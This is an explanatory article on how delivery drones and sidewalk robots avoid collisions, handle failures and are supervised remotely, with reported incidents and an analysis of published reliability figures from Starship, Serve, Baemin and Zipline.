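Strategic deconfliction works only between drones whose companies share their flight plans, so it can't prevent a conflict with, for example, a medical helicopter. Under current US conditions, a delivery drone must give way to every crewed aircraft. *Detect-and-avoid* systems handle this during the flight. They must find the other aircraft, predict whether the two paths will come too close and steer the drone away in time.

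A drone can most easily keep clear of another aircraft when that aircraft broadcasts its position. Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that sends their satellite-derived position about once a second. A drone with a receiver can pick up the signal from many kilometres away, even in darkness or bad weather, and calculate how close the aircraft will come. Some pilots use a portable, low-power version, which the FAA calls electronic conspicuity.

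Some light aeroplanes, helicopters and balloons broadcast nothing, which makes them much harder to find. The drone has to detect them with its own sensors, such as cameras, radar or microphones. Zipline chose microphones for its older fixed-wing aircraft, and sUAS News' *Zipline* (2023) reports that it had been developing them for about five years. They sit on eight probes sticking out from the front of the wing, according to Popular Science's *These drones can avoid midair collisions by listening for other aircraft*. Crosby's *Zipline Unveils New Acoustic-Based Detect and Avoid Technology* gives the system's range as up to 2,000 metres in every direction, while FreightWaves gives it as up to 2 miles (3.2 km).

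Even at 2,000 metres, a drone has little time to avoid a helicopter. If the drone is flying at 113 km/h and the helicopter is approaching head-on at 185 km/h, they meet in 24 seconds. The helicopter's noise takes about five of those seconds to reach the drone, which leaves 19 seconds to identify it, choose a manoeuvre and get out of the way.

The manoeuvre can also take the drone out of its reserved volume and into the path of another drone. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), which concerns air taxis and cargo aircraft over cities, warns that planning before launch and changes of speed or heading in flight can interfere with each other and create new risks. Drones could reduce this risk by exchanging messages directly, but *Intent-First Aerial V2V* notes that current drone traffic management designs do not specify the radio channel, the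 message format or how a drone would check that a message is genuine. The industry has not settled how much to rely on each approach, and Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagree.

A proposed American rule for BVLOS flights, known as Part 108, would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, objects on behalf of groups that include firefighting and ambulance pilots, balloonists and parachutists. Existing rules generally give right of way to the less manoeuvrable aircraft, and a balloonist can do little to get out of a drone's way. A pilot would also have to see a drone the size of a large dining table early enough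 to avoid it. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under government review on 3 December, four days before its legal deadline. He adds that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, has found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

### What a drone does when something fails

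When something fails, a drone can continue, return, land or, on some models, release a parachute. The best choice depends on what has failed and what still works.

If the radio link to the supervisor fails, the drone still has its route in memory, so it can usually finish the trip or fly home. One reason to continue as planned in shared airspace is that other companies' software has already allowed for that route, while an unexpected return could cross airspace reserved for another drone. The drone's own sensors can still detect crewed aircraft, but the supervisor can no longer warn it about a newly closed area.

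Losing the satellite position is more serious. As on a sidewalk robot, motion sensors can fill a short gap, and cameras can correct the sensors' errors if the software has a stored image or map of the ground below. Once the position is too uncertain, the software cannot tell whether the drone is still inside its reserved volume or clear of buildings, so landing early is usually safer than trying to fly all the way home.

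The effect of a motor failure depends on the drone's design and on when the failure happens. A drone with four lifting propellers and no wing can rarely keep full control after losing one, while a drone with six or more can often share the load among the rest. On a winged drone, a failed lifting motor may cause no immediate trouble in cruise flight, but it becomes dangerous when the drone slows to hover or land and the wing stops carrying its weight.

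A low battery usually gives more warning. If the software compares the remaining charge with the energy needed to get home, it can abandon a delivery while the drone can still reach several landing places. That number falls as the drone keeps flying.

Zipline says that its aircraft run more than 500 safety checks a second in flight and that the software automatically chooses the safest response. For a minor fault, it may notify the maintenance team or send the drone back immediately. If the drone must come down at once, it releases its parachute, stops its propellers and sounds an alarm, and a local team goes to collect it. If a customer pulls on the line or tangles it, the pod and the drone detach from each other. The pod has its own parachute in case something goes wrong while it is too high to land safely.

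A parachute slows a drone's fall but gives little control over where it lands. A drone that descends from 100 metres at 5 metres a second takes 20 seconds to land, long enough for a wind of 36 km/h to carry it 200 metres. In September 2026, a Zipline aircraft came down by parachute in the traffic lanes of a Texas highway, without hurting anyone.

### Three designs compared

The FAA filings and company statements that DroneXL, Axios and Ryan report show how differently the three companies have dealt with these problems:

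| | Zipline P2 | Wing Hummingbird 8000-A | Amazon MK30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with package | 28.6 kg | 11 kg | 37.7 kg |
| Largest package | 3.6 kg | 2.3–3 kg, depending on the source | 2.3 kg |
| Delivery radius | 16 km | 10 km | 12 km |
| Height while delivering | about 90 m | 7 m | 4 m |
| Delivery method | Powered pod on a line | Package on a line | Drop |
| Parachute | On the aircraft and the pod | None | None |

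Wing reduces the harm from a fall mainly by keeping its aircraft light. If both fell from the same height, ignoring air resistance, an MK30 would hit the ground with more than three times the energy of Wing's larger model. Wing also has a smaller model, the Hummingbird, which weighs about 6 kg. A parachute would add weight to a light aircraft and use some of its small payload capacity. Ben Berlin, a lawyer at Zipline, says in Autonomy Global's *Evolving BVLOS Rules, Systems and Tactics for Integrated Airspace* that a lightweight drone on a low-risk flight may not need a parachute or triple backup systems.

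That argument does not work for the MK30, which is the heaviest of the three and has no parachute. To be safe after a failure, it must stay under control long enough to land, and Amazon has published little about how many of its six propellers it can lose and still do so. DroneXL sent all three companies the same questions about such failures in September 2026. Amazon and Wing had not replied by the deadline. Zipline said that its flight-critical systems have no single point of failure, but did not say how many of the P2's five propellers can fail before the parachute opens.

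### Why supervisors have few manual controls

Zipline manages all its American flights from two remote centres, where staff monitor each one. They have no joystick and the aircraft sends no live video, but steering by hand would seldom help.

Reaction time is one reason. According to the FAA's *There’s More to VLOS Than Meets the Eye*, a US Navy study found that an undistracted pilot takes 12.5 seconds on average to react to another aircraft. In the head-on example above, that would take about two-thirds of the 19 seconds available. A supervisor with many drones on the screen would probably take longer, since they would first have to notice which one was in trouble. Radio and video delays would add more time.

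Manual steering also disrupts the traffic system. A supervisor who turns a drone away from one danger may take it out of its reserved volume, and cannot see which other flights have reserved the airspace beside it. The software can check all those reservations before it changes the drone's course. According to CANSO's article, a pilot or flight coordinator has usually had some part in such changes at first, but this becomes harder as the number of flights grows, and most solutions are expected to be fully automatic. After a parachute release, no one can steer the drone because its propellers have stopped.

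Supervisors are therefore limited to broad orders such as hold, return or land, and can also stop launches across a whole area. These orders help most when the supervisor has information that the software lacks. If a fire brigade calls to say its helicopter is on the way, the supervisor can close that area on the map, and the planning software will keep every later flight out of it. Drones already inside still have to leave or land, and software can work out a separate path for each much faster than a person could.

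## When a vehicle can be left unwatched

A supervisor without a joystick could still watch one vehicle for its whole trip and order it to stop or land. Companies that do not pay anyone to do this rely, mostly without spelling it out, on an argument with three premises:

1. The vehicle detects when it cannot cope.
2. It can then reach a safe state by itself, for example by stopping or landing.
3. That state stays safe until help arrives.

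If all three hold, nobody needs to watch the vehicle, and people need only be on call.

A supervisor who watches continuously can make up for some of a vehicle's failures but not others. If the software misses a hazard, it sends no request for help, so a supervisor on call would not know about the hazard, while one who is watching might see it. If a drone loses a propeller and cannot land under control, even a watching supervisor can do little except note where it falls. News reports and accident investigations show how such failures happen but not how often, because hardly anyone reports an uneventful delivery.

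### Trouble the software does not detect

In late March 2026, two delivery robots smashed through glass bus shelters in Chicago within about two days. In videos that Popular Science describes, the first, a Serve Robotics robot, drives almost halfway past the shelter and then suddenly turns into the glass. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors had failed at once, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). The company fits several sensors so that one will detect what another misses, and Kashani called the triple failure unusual.

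The sensors are very unlikely to fail independently. If they did, and each missed a pane of glass once in 100 passes, all three would miss it together once in a million passes. But if the light and clean glass defeat all three on one pass in 1,000, the robot will miss the pane at least a thousand times as often. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, explained that dirt and snow make shelters easier to detect in winter, until rain washes the glass clean. A sensor that works differently would therefore help more than another camera. A student in Kumar's laboratory is developing an ultrasonic sensor, because sound does not pass through glass.

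A person watching the video would probably have known from the roof and posts that the shelter had glass walls. But the robot was driving normally until it turned, so the watcher would have had a second or two at most to react.

In the other Chicago crash, a supervisor chose to steer the robot around one of the posts, through the shelter, according to a Coco Robotics statement quoted by GRASP Lab. Coco said dull light had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect. It has since told its supervisors never to steer through a shelter. Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near shelters. Software that used a map to keep robots out of every bus shelter would probably have prevented both crashes with nobody watching.

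A robot can detect a person and still respond badly. In September 2025, news spread of a collision in West Hollywood, California, between a Serve robot and a man with cerebral palsy on a mobility scooter. He said that the robot blocked him wherever he moved and then cut across in front of him. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), Serve said that the system that predicts pedestrians' intentions and gives way to them had instead made the robot get in his way. Something similar happens when two people meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side. The software probably counted each of the robot's moves as giving way, so nothing would have triggered a call for help.

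A supervisor watching continuously could well have prevented this collision. The robot got in the man's way more than once, so an attentive person would have had time to see the pattern and order a stop. Serve said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely at the time (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). A simple rule to stand still after two failed attempts to give way, and let the person choose a side, might have worked as well as a supervisor.

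Conor Shannon, a cyclist in Jersey City, New Jersey, suffered worse injuries on 22 October 2025. He was riding home at about 5 p.m. when an Avride robot moved into the bicycle lane in front of him, according to the Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026). He went over the handlebars, broke his collarbone and had a concussion. A witness told News 12 that the robot pulled out directly into his path and soon afterwards tried to turn and finish its delivery. She blocked it with her leg and photographed it before it left. These accounts come from a man who plans to sue and one bystander, so the cause remains unsettled.

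A supervisor glancing between several screens would probably not have seen Shannon in time, but one who had to approve every move off the pavement could have checked the bicycle lane first. Each approval would take a few seconds of attention, and the supervisor would not need to watch the vehicle while it stayed on the pavement.

A Starship robot on Arizona State University's Tempe campus reversed into a 73-year-old parking attendant who had let it pass and was crossing behind it. According to the police report that KJZZ (2026) describes, she fell on her back, and the robot reversed into her again as she lay there. She had a 10 cm cut near her elbow and trouble walking. A supervisor would have needed to see behind the robot before it changed direction to prevent the first impact. Anyone watching after that could have prevented the second if a stop command reached the robot quickly enough.

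In the Tempe and Jersey City collisions and the Serve crash in Chicago, the robot moved again soon after hitting something. Futurism's *Shelter in Place* (2026) reports that the Chicago robot jerked back and forth to shake off the broken glass, which put more of it on the pavement. A supervisor may have been in control by then. If not, the software either did not register the impact or did not treat it as a reason to stay still and call someone. An impact sensor that stopped the motors and alerted a supervisor would cost far less than continuous watching and would at least prevent a second injury.

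If a robot does not detect a collision, the company may also have no record of it unless the victim complains. A Philadelphia woman bumped by an Avride robot could not work out which government agency tracks such incidents, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that no federal agency does.

### Stopping on the ground and landing from the air

A sidewalk robot travelling at 6 km/h stops within half a metre if it brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared. A drone has to fly home or land with whatever working propellers, sensors and battery charge it has left.

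Two accidents involving Amazon's MK30 drone show how much a drone's ability to reach a safe state by itself depends on the damage. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, after completing a delivery. Its software then brought it down in what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, according to FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025). Video appears to show the drone tangled in the cable and then descending slowly. The cable needed repair, but nobody was hurt. The software had not detected the cable, but it brought the drone to a safe state after the impact.

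A year later, on 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller as it climbed away from a delivery in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. The customer said it flew "like a sick bird", according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*, and it crashed onto a neighbour's garage. This suggests that losing one of its six propellers can be enough to lose control, at least close to the ground, although the cable may also have pulled at the aircraft or damaged something else. The FAA is investigating, and its preliminary report gives no cause.

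In WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, Michael Healander, head of the drone-traffic company Airspace Link, says a pilot monitors Amazon's flights in Michigan. The customer, standing in his garden, realized that the drone was under a wire and would rise into it. To prevent the crash, a remote supervisor would have needed a camera that could show a thin cable above the drone and a way to stop the climb within a second or two. Healander suggested better detection on the aircraft.

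The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, has documented the Tolleson crane collisions in more detail. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. On 1 October 2025 they finished the morning scan at about 6:58 and found nothing, according to Unmanned Airspace's summary, *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The crane was already at the site, but its crew raised it only between 7:30 and 8:00. At 9:49 an MK30 drone on its planned route, about 60 metres above the ground, flew into the boom. The air was calm and visibility was good, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025). The drone's battery came loose and caught fire.

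At 9:58 a second MK30 hit the same crane, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). The first drone's data ended 99 seconds after it left the delivery centre. If the second flight was about as long, that drone was still at the centre for about seven minutes after the first stopped sending data. A supervisor watching a forward camera might have seen the boom in time to save the first drone, but would have had only seconds to act. No one needed to watch video to save the second, because software could hold every launch in an area as soon as one aircraft stops sending data in mid-flight.

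According to FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*, Amazon said it was confident that there was no issue with the drones or their supporting technology, but it also introduced extra visual inspections to look for cranes. These are consistent only if the ground crew, not the drones, was responsible for finding cranes. In that case, the drones could not safely fly unwatched through airspace that nobody had checked for nearly three hours.

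In February 2026 an Amazon MK30 drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, and fell to the ground. Ryan's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* reports that a resident who was filming said it seemed to move slowly towards the building. BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026) reports that Amazon said the drone was in vertical flight at the time. A person watching a screen might notice such a slow drift. But if the software had the drone's position wrong, ordering it to hold might not have helped, because it would have used the same wrong position to do so.

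Wing also lost a drone on 1 March 2026, when one crashed on a return flight in Kemah, near Houston, and caught fire. Nobody was hurt. Yanko Design's *Wing’s Walmart drones are coming to Denver and Seattle* (2026) gives a power line as the suspected cause. If so, a supervisor would probably not have prevented the crash, because a wire is very hard to see on video from a moving aircraft.

Two accidents outside the delivery business show that a pilot who is watching a drone may still be unable to prevent an accident. On 1 June 2026 a police drone weighing more than 7 kg was flying about 116 metres above West Bridgford, England, when its controller displayed a warning to land. The pilot, who was overseeing only this drone, began to bring it back. Nine seconds later further warnings appeared, and the drone began to spin and fell onto a residential street, according to UKNIP's *Police Drone Plunges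 380ft onto Residential Street in Nottinghamshire* (2026). One of its folding arms had not been locked, and the checklist did not require anyone to check this.

At a drone show in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024, the pilot lost control of 43 drones and continued the show. One of them hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the NTSB found the flight area was 18 metres out of place and the pilot had not updated the virtual boundary before take-off. The pilot told investigators that intervening could have created more hazards, but that another five or ten minutes of checks would have made the difference. A person could have found both errors on the ground, with no time pressure.

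### Waiting for help

How safe a stop is depends on where the vehicle stops. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide breaks down in the middle of a pavement 1.8 metres wide. It leaves 60 cm on each side, too little for most wheelchairs. If it moves to one edge before stopping, it leaves 1.2 metres, and most people can get past. The software may record both stops as successful fallbacks.

Ardy Kassakhian, a councillor in Glendale, California, told MyJoyOnline that he had seen broken-down robots obstruct the city's rather narrow pavements, and a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person. A transport consultant saw two robots block each other outside a Miami restaurant until one finally backed out, according to WSOC-TV's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*. The two robots blocked the way even though each could wait there safely.

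A supervisor on call can resolve most such cases if the robot reports them. Continuous watching would save only the time the supervisor needs to pick up the request and understand the scene, and it would not help a robot with a broken wheel.

That saved time matters much more on a road. In December 2024, a Serve robot moved into a turning lane at a West Hollywood junction as a driverless Waymo taxi approached, and the two collided at low speed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 881*. A robot that stops in such a lane depends on every approaching vehicle braking in time. A Chicago resident campaigning to suspend the robots also told MyJoyOnline there were reports that they had blocked emergency vehicles by behaving erratically at crossings, though he gave no details. If a robot gets stuck just before the lights change, a supervisor who is already watching may be able to drive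 it off the road, but one who first has to open the video and work out where the robot is will often be too late.

A safe place to stop can become unsafe. On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, were investigating a possible weapons incident when Dot, a DoorDash delivery robot, approached. It did not respond to officers' commands to turn around and continued towards their perimeter, according to *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*. Geo News (2026) reports that officers had to contact the company, which sent a technician. Mediafax adds that the officers had to change their plan for entering the house.

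DoorDash replied that its robot "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely, according to a statement quoted by Moritz on the legal site FindLaw. That may well be accurate. A robot designed to stand still when people surround it will also stand still at a police operation, where the officers want it to leave. A person watching the video would very probably have recognized the police cars and turned the robot back before it reached them. A supervisor on call would very probably have done the same if the software had sent an alert about the blocked street or if the police could have contacted the supervisor directly.

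Drones can remain dangerous after they come down. The one in Huntington Woods ended up among power lines, and the electricity company had to shut off a supply line before anyone could remove it. Amazon's team arrived soon after the crash, but the recovery took about three hours, according to Infobae's *Un dron de Amazon chocó contra un garaje durante una entrega* (2026). The Zipline aircraft that parachuted onto a Texas highway also posed a greater risk the longer it stayed there. A remote supervisor can shorten the wait by calling the emergency services at once, but an automatic alert with the drone's location would do nearly as well.

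### What the companies reply

Coco first responded to the Chicago crash by saying that its robots travel at no more than about 8 km/h. Low speed and weight make most collisions minor. An empty Starship robot moving at 6 km/h has about 53 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what a bowling ball has after falling from a table. Low speed is a much weaker defense when the robot is only an obstacle. Shannon's injuries came largely from his own speed and his fall, and a robot reversing slowly hurt the woman in Tempe.

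Some delivery robots are heavier and faster. Dot weighs about 159 kg and can reach 32 km/h (Klebanov, 2025, *Meet Dot*). At that speed it has about 120 times the kinetic energy of the Starship robot and would need about 13 metres to stop with the same moderate braking.

Companies also point to safety systems on the vehicle itself. Serve Robotics' robots have automatic emergency brakes, and the company also lists software that recognizes wheelchairs and makes the robot give way or leave the pavement. This is a stronger argument than low speed, because a robot can brake without waiting for a video signal or a person's reaction. But emergency braking cannot respond to glass that the sensors have missed, and in West Hollywood the system for giving way caused the obstruction. Streeter (2026), Serve's head of safety, writes in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* that safe delivery also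 requires "thoughtful operations and oversight".

Wing's drones have a comparable system for the moment of delivery. According to DRONELIFE, the drone moves around a car or garden chair that is in the way, or returns to base with the package if it can't do so safely. Turning back works well here because the drone is still undamaged and has energy in reserve.

The most convincing reply is to limit where the robots operate. David Rodriguez, a co-founder of Robot.com, told WSOC-TV that robots should not use a pavement where they cannot pass a person in a wheelchair, though he would not give a minimum width. Such a rule keeps robots out of places where they would trap someone if they stopped, so it works even when the software fails. However, the company loses customers on narrow streets. West Hollywood gives companies another reason to respect such limits by imposing penalties when robots leave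 their permitted area or obstruct disabled people.

A fixed boundary cannaccount for hazards that appear during the day, such as a new crane or a police operation, so a company needs current information about the whole area. One person who follows building work, police notices and road closures can protect every vehicle there, which is a better use of attention than watching each vehicle's camera for the same hazards.

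Delivery robots have also drawn few complaints in many places. In Santa Monica, California, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge of the programme says he hears only occasionally from someone a robot has treated "brusquely". The scarcity of complaints makes it unlikely that the worst incidents are typical, but it does not prove that few things go wrong.

### Where the argument holds

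Whether a vehicle can safely go unwatched depends on where it is and what is happening around it, so the answer can change several times during one trip. For a stop that only a person can resolve, the condition is

$$T_{\text{safe}} > T_{\text{answer}} + T_{\text{handling}}$$

where $T_{\text{safe}}$ is how long the vehicle can stay where it is without endangering or trapping anyone, $T_{\text{answer}}$ is how long it waits for a supervisor, and $T_{\text{handling}}$ is the handling time. If a supervisor takes one minute to answer and three to solve the problem, a robot must be able to wait four minutes. It can do so at the edge of a wide pavement, but not on a crossing when the lights are about to change. If only a field worker can help, the journey there replaces the handling time and may take much longer.

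The number of vehicles per supervisor therefore affects safety as well as cost. A stop that is safe when one person supervises ten robots may be unsafe when the same person supervises 40 and takes five minutes to respond.

The argument for leaving a sidewalk robot unwatched at walking pace is strongest on wide, familiar pavements, provided that the robot pulls to the side before stopping and that any impact stops it and alerts someone. The argument is weak on roads and in bicycle lanes, where a supervisor should be looking before the robot leaves the kerb unless the company can show that its software judges traffic at least as well as an attentive person. Four 30-second crossings would take two minutes of a 25-minute trip, so the robot could still travel unwatched more than 90% of the time.

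Drones need less watching but more preparation. A person or a reliable sensor must have checked the route and delivery point recently enough to find a new crane or a thin cable. The aircraft must be able to land under control after losing a propeller, or at least release a parachute over a place where few people are likely to be. The system must also stop further launches when one aircraft disappears. A supervisor watching every flight could stop the next launch, but the other safeguards have to be in place before take-off.

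## How reliability is measured and what the published figures show

How long a vehicle can go unwatched and how many vehicles one supervisor can look after depend on how often the vehicles run into problems. Companies usually describe reliability with a percentage, nearly always above 99. But Baemin's is a share of distance, Serve's is a share of deliveries, and Starship doesn't say on its home page what its 99% is a share of.

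### What each measure counts

The *distance share* is the percentage of total distance that vehicles cover without a person driving them. It measures how much of the driving people still do, but not how often they have to step in. It also doesn't count remote advice, because the software still does the driving. A fleet whose only human help was remote advice could therefore report 100%.

*Interventions per kilometre* and *interventions per delivery* reflect a supervisor's workload more closely, but they depend on what a company counts. If a supervisor must approve every road crossing, for example, each approval takes several seconds of attention but is not strictly an intervention, because it leaves the robot's plan unchanged. Serve Robotics describes its supervisors in its annual report as available to help in "specific, predefined situations", and a company could leave such planned help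 out of its count. The two measures can also diverge, because longer trips raise interventions per delivery even if the robots drive no worse.

The *completion rate* is the share of orders that reach the customer. Restaurants and customers care about it most, but a delivery counts as complete whether the robot drove itself or a person steered it all the way. Coco's robots, for example, could have had a near-perfect completion rate when people still drove them on every trip.

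*Time to recover* is measured from when a vehicle needs help until it is moving under its own software again. The average can be low even when a few recoveries take much longer. For example, 99 recoveries of one minute and one of two hours average just over two minutes.

*Collisions and injuries per kilometre* measure harm directly. These events are rare, so a company needs a lot of driving to estimate their rates, and someone has to notice and report each one.

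Two invented fleets, each making 1,000 deliveries over 2,000 km, show how far these measures can conflict. Fleet A's software attempts every stretch and alerts a supervisor only when it is stuck, usually to have the robot moved about 10 metres. Fleet B's software hands over control before difficult stretches, such as a street market, and a supervisor drives about 400 metres each time.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
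|---|---|---|
| Distance driven without help | 99.5% | 98% |
| Deliveries completed | 99.9% | 99% |
| Interventions per delivery | 1 | 0.1 |
| Interventions per kilometre | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Handling time per intervention | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Total handling time | 16.7 hours | 10 hours |
| Collisions per 1,000 km | 2 | 0.5 |

Fleet A has the better distance share and completion rate, but it interrupts its supervisors ten times as often, takes up two-thirds more of their time and has four times as many collisions.

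*CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case from simulation. It tested seven navigation methods, with 100 runs each, on a simulated delivery robot carrying popcorn along busy pavements. A run ended in "physical assistance" if a collision tipped the robot over or the accumulated impacts passed a set limit. NavDP needed this on only 9% of its runs, the fewest of any method, because it barely moved. It ran out of time on the other 91% and made no deliveries on time. The most successful method, CANVAS, made 70% of its deliveries on time but needed physical assistance on 20% of its runs.

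The ranking reverses when rescues are counted per kilometre. NavDP covered about 11 metres per run and CANVAS about 114, judging by their average speeds and running times. NavDP therefore needed roughly eight rescues per kilometre, and CANVAS fewer than two.

### Baemin's 99.2% of distance

Baemin's robots drive more than 7,000 km a month and cover 99.2% of that distance without help, according to The Korea Times. People handle the other 0.8%, or about 56 km a month. When the service began, the robots also drove about 56 km a month autonomously.

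How many interventions 56 km represents depends on how far a person moves the robot each time. The service runs 14 hours a day, or about 420 hours a month. With the three-minute handling time from the earlier example, the workload for the whole fleet could be either of these:

| Distance covered per intervention | Interventions per month | Interventions per hour of service | Handling time per hour of service |
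|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 560 | 1.3 | 4 minutes |
| 10 metres | 5,600 | 13.3 | 40 minutes |

In the first case, a single supervisor has almost nothing to do and could take on many more robots. In the second, the supervisor is busy for two-thirds of every hour, and doubling the fleet would require a second person. Both fleets would report 99.2%, so a company cannot work out how many supervisors to employ from that percentage alone.

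Driving is a small part of the supervisors' work in either case. At 5 km/h, driving 56 km takes about 11 hours a month, or less than two minutes per hour of service. Supervisors spend the rest of the handling time working out what has happened and what to do about it, which the distance share does not measure. If Baemin's supervisors also give advice without driving, they intervene more often than either row of the table indicates.

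Baemin also reports that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. The Korea Times does not give that level. A drop from eight per delivery, for example, would leave about one intervention per trip, while a drop from one would leave about one in every eight trips. The improvement is more convincing because the average distance per order rose by 17% between March 2025 and October 2026, while the time from dispatch to customer pick-up fell by 17%. Baemin evidently did not improve its result by slowing its robots down, as NavDP did, or by giving them shorter trips.

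The monthly number of interventions has probably still risen, because the robots' monthly autonomous distance has grown about 125-fold since launch. If deliveries have grown about a hundredfold, an eightfold fall in interventions per delivery would mean roughly 12 times as many interventions a month as at launch.

### Starship's 99%

Starship Technologies' home page, *Leading the world in autonomous delivery*, describes the company's robots as "99% autonomous" without defining the term. In Pulse 2.0's interview *Starship*, Chris Smith, the company's vice president of hardware engineering, said that the robots make more than 125,000 road crossings a day and that 99% of these happen without human intervention. At that rate, a person intervenes in about 1,250 crossings a day.

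A press release, Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026), describes the daily crossings as happening "without active human supervision". This is compatible with Smith's figure if nobody watches a crossing until the robot asks for help. The release also gives totals of 10 million deliveries, 22 million km and about 200 million crossings. An average delivery therefore involves 2.2 km of driving and 20 crossings, which is enough to work out what different meanings of "99% autonomous" would imply:

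| If the 99% is a share of | Interventions per 1,000 deliveries |
|---|---|
| Deliveries | At least 10 |
| Road crossings | At least 200, plus any on pavements |
| Distance, at 100 metres per intervention | 220 |
| Distance, at 10 metres per intervention | 2,200 |

The highest figure is 220 times the lowest. Smith's definition is the only one from a named Starship executive, so the best estimate is at least one intervention for every five deliveries. The actual rate could be much higher, because he did not say how often robots need help on pavements.

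People intervene at 1% of crossings across the fleet, but that figure combines easy and difficult crossings. Robots cross a road every 110 metres on average, so many of the crossings are probably on quiet side streets. If one crossing in 20 is difficult and people intervene only at those, they intervene at a fifth of them. A supervisor's workload in a new district would then depend much more on its main roads than on the fleet-wide 1%.

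Starship's daily figure is also approximate. The company reported 140,000 crossings a day when it had made 4 million deliveries, but 125,000 at both 8 million and 10 million. The 99% may be rounded too, and a true value of 98.5% would mean 50% more interventions.

### Serve's completed deliveries

Serve Robotics has published a delivery completion rate since at least early 2025. Its *Earnings Release* (2025) for the first quarter gives "up to 99.8% average delivery completion", which might mean its best average rather than its usual one. NVIDIA, which supplies Serve's computers, gives the same rate for more than 100,000 deliveries since 2021 in its case study *How Serve Robotics Achieved 99.8% Success for Last-Mile Autonomous Delivery*. Serve repeated the figure in its annual results in March 2026 and raised it to 99.9% for the second and third quarters.

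Ali Kashani, the chief executive, gave the clearest definition in the November 2026 investor call that Benzinga transcribed. He said that of every 1,000 deliveries the robots pick up, 999 reach the customer successfully. The rise from 99.8% to 99.9% halves the failures, from two per 1,000 to one. A listed company can be sued for misleading investors, so the rate is probably accurate by Kashani's definition.

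This definition starts the count at pick-up, so it leaves out orders that go to a human courier because the robot broke down on its way to the restaurant. Kashani did not say whether a very late delivery counts as successful. The rate also does not show how many of the 999 deliveries needed a supervisor, or whether a field worker had to rescue the robot afterwards.

The completion rate also does not measure how much the robots are used, because it covers only the orders they receive. In the second quarter of 2026, the rate was 99.9%, but deliveries through Uber fell for the first time after 17 quarters of growth. Serve Robotics (2026) blamed low use of its robots and cut its revenue forecast for the year from $26 million to between $9 million and $10 million.

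The rate also doesn't reflect robots that are out of action. In its annual results, Serve Robotics (2026) reports that an average of 547 robots made deliveries each day in the last quarter of 2025, although it had deployed 2,000 by the end of the year. Many of those were new, since Serve deployed the 2,000th only in mid-December. *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot*, a blog post from June (Jaimin, 2026), gives a later daily average of 812, or about 40% of the fleet. The others may have been charging, under repair or without work. The robots that went out in late 2025 were available for about 12 hours a day.

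Serve has told investors that its intervention rates have fallen, but not what the rates are. In Serve Robotics' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), its finance chief, Brian Read, reports a "meaningful reduction" in intervention rates during the third quarter of 2025. He adds, also without figures, that the robots drove a larger share of their miles autonomously in the last week of the quarter than in the first. Comparing two weeks is weak evidence, since weather or the opening of a new area could affect either. The one-third reduction that Serve claims for its new navigation model is more specific, but Serve gives no starting figure for that either.

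BTW Media examined Serve's public record, including its annual report, and found no intervention rate, no number of supervisors per active robot and no total from which to calculate an incident rate. Jaimin also concludes that neither Serve nor Starship discloses how often people help its robots. Both companies must know, because they have to schedule supervisors. One plausible reason for keeping the number private is that competitors could use it to estimate their costs.

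City governments could collect some of the missing data. BTW Media describes an earlier interim policy in Palo Alto, California, that required companies to report significant collisions and safety issues within 24 hours. Such reports let a city count the most serious events, but to calculate a rate it would also need to know how far the robots had driven there. It would learn little about supervision, because a company would have no reason to report that someone had helped a robot around a parked van.

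### What a record without serious accidents proves

Drone companies often report their safety as the distance they have flown without a serious accident. By July 2026 Zipline had flown more than 135 million miles (217 million km) "without a safety incident", according to Logupdate Africa's *Zipline's 13X growth fuels US expansion, new hires* (2026).

Such a record limits how high the true accident rate could be. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

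$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

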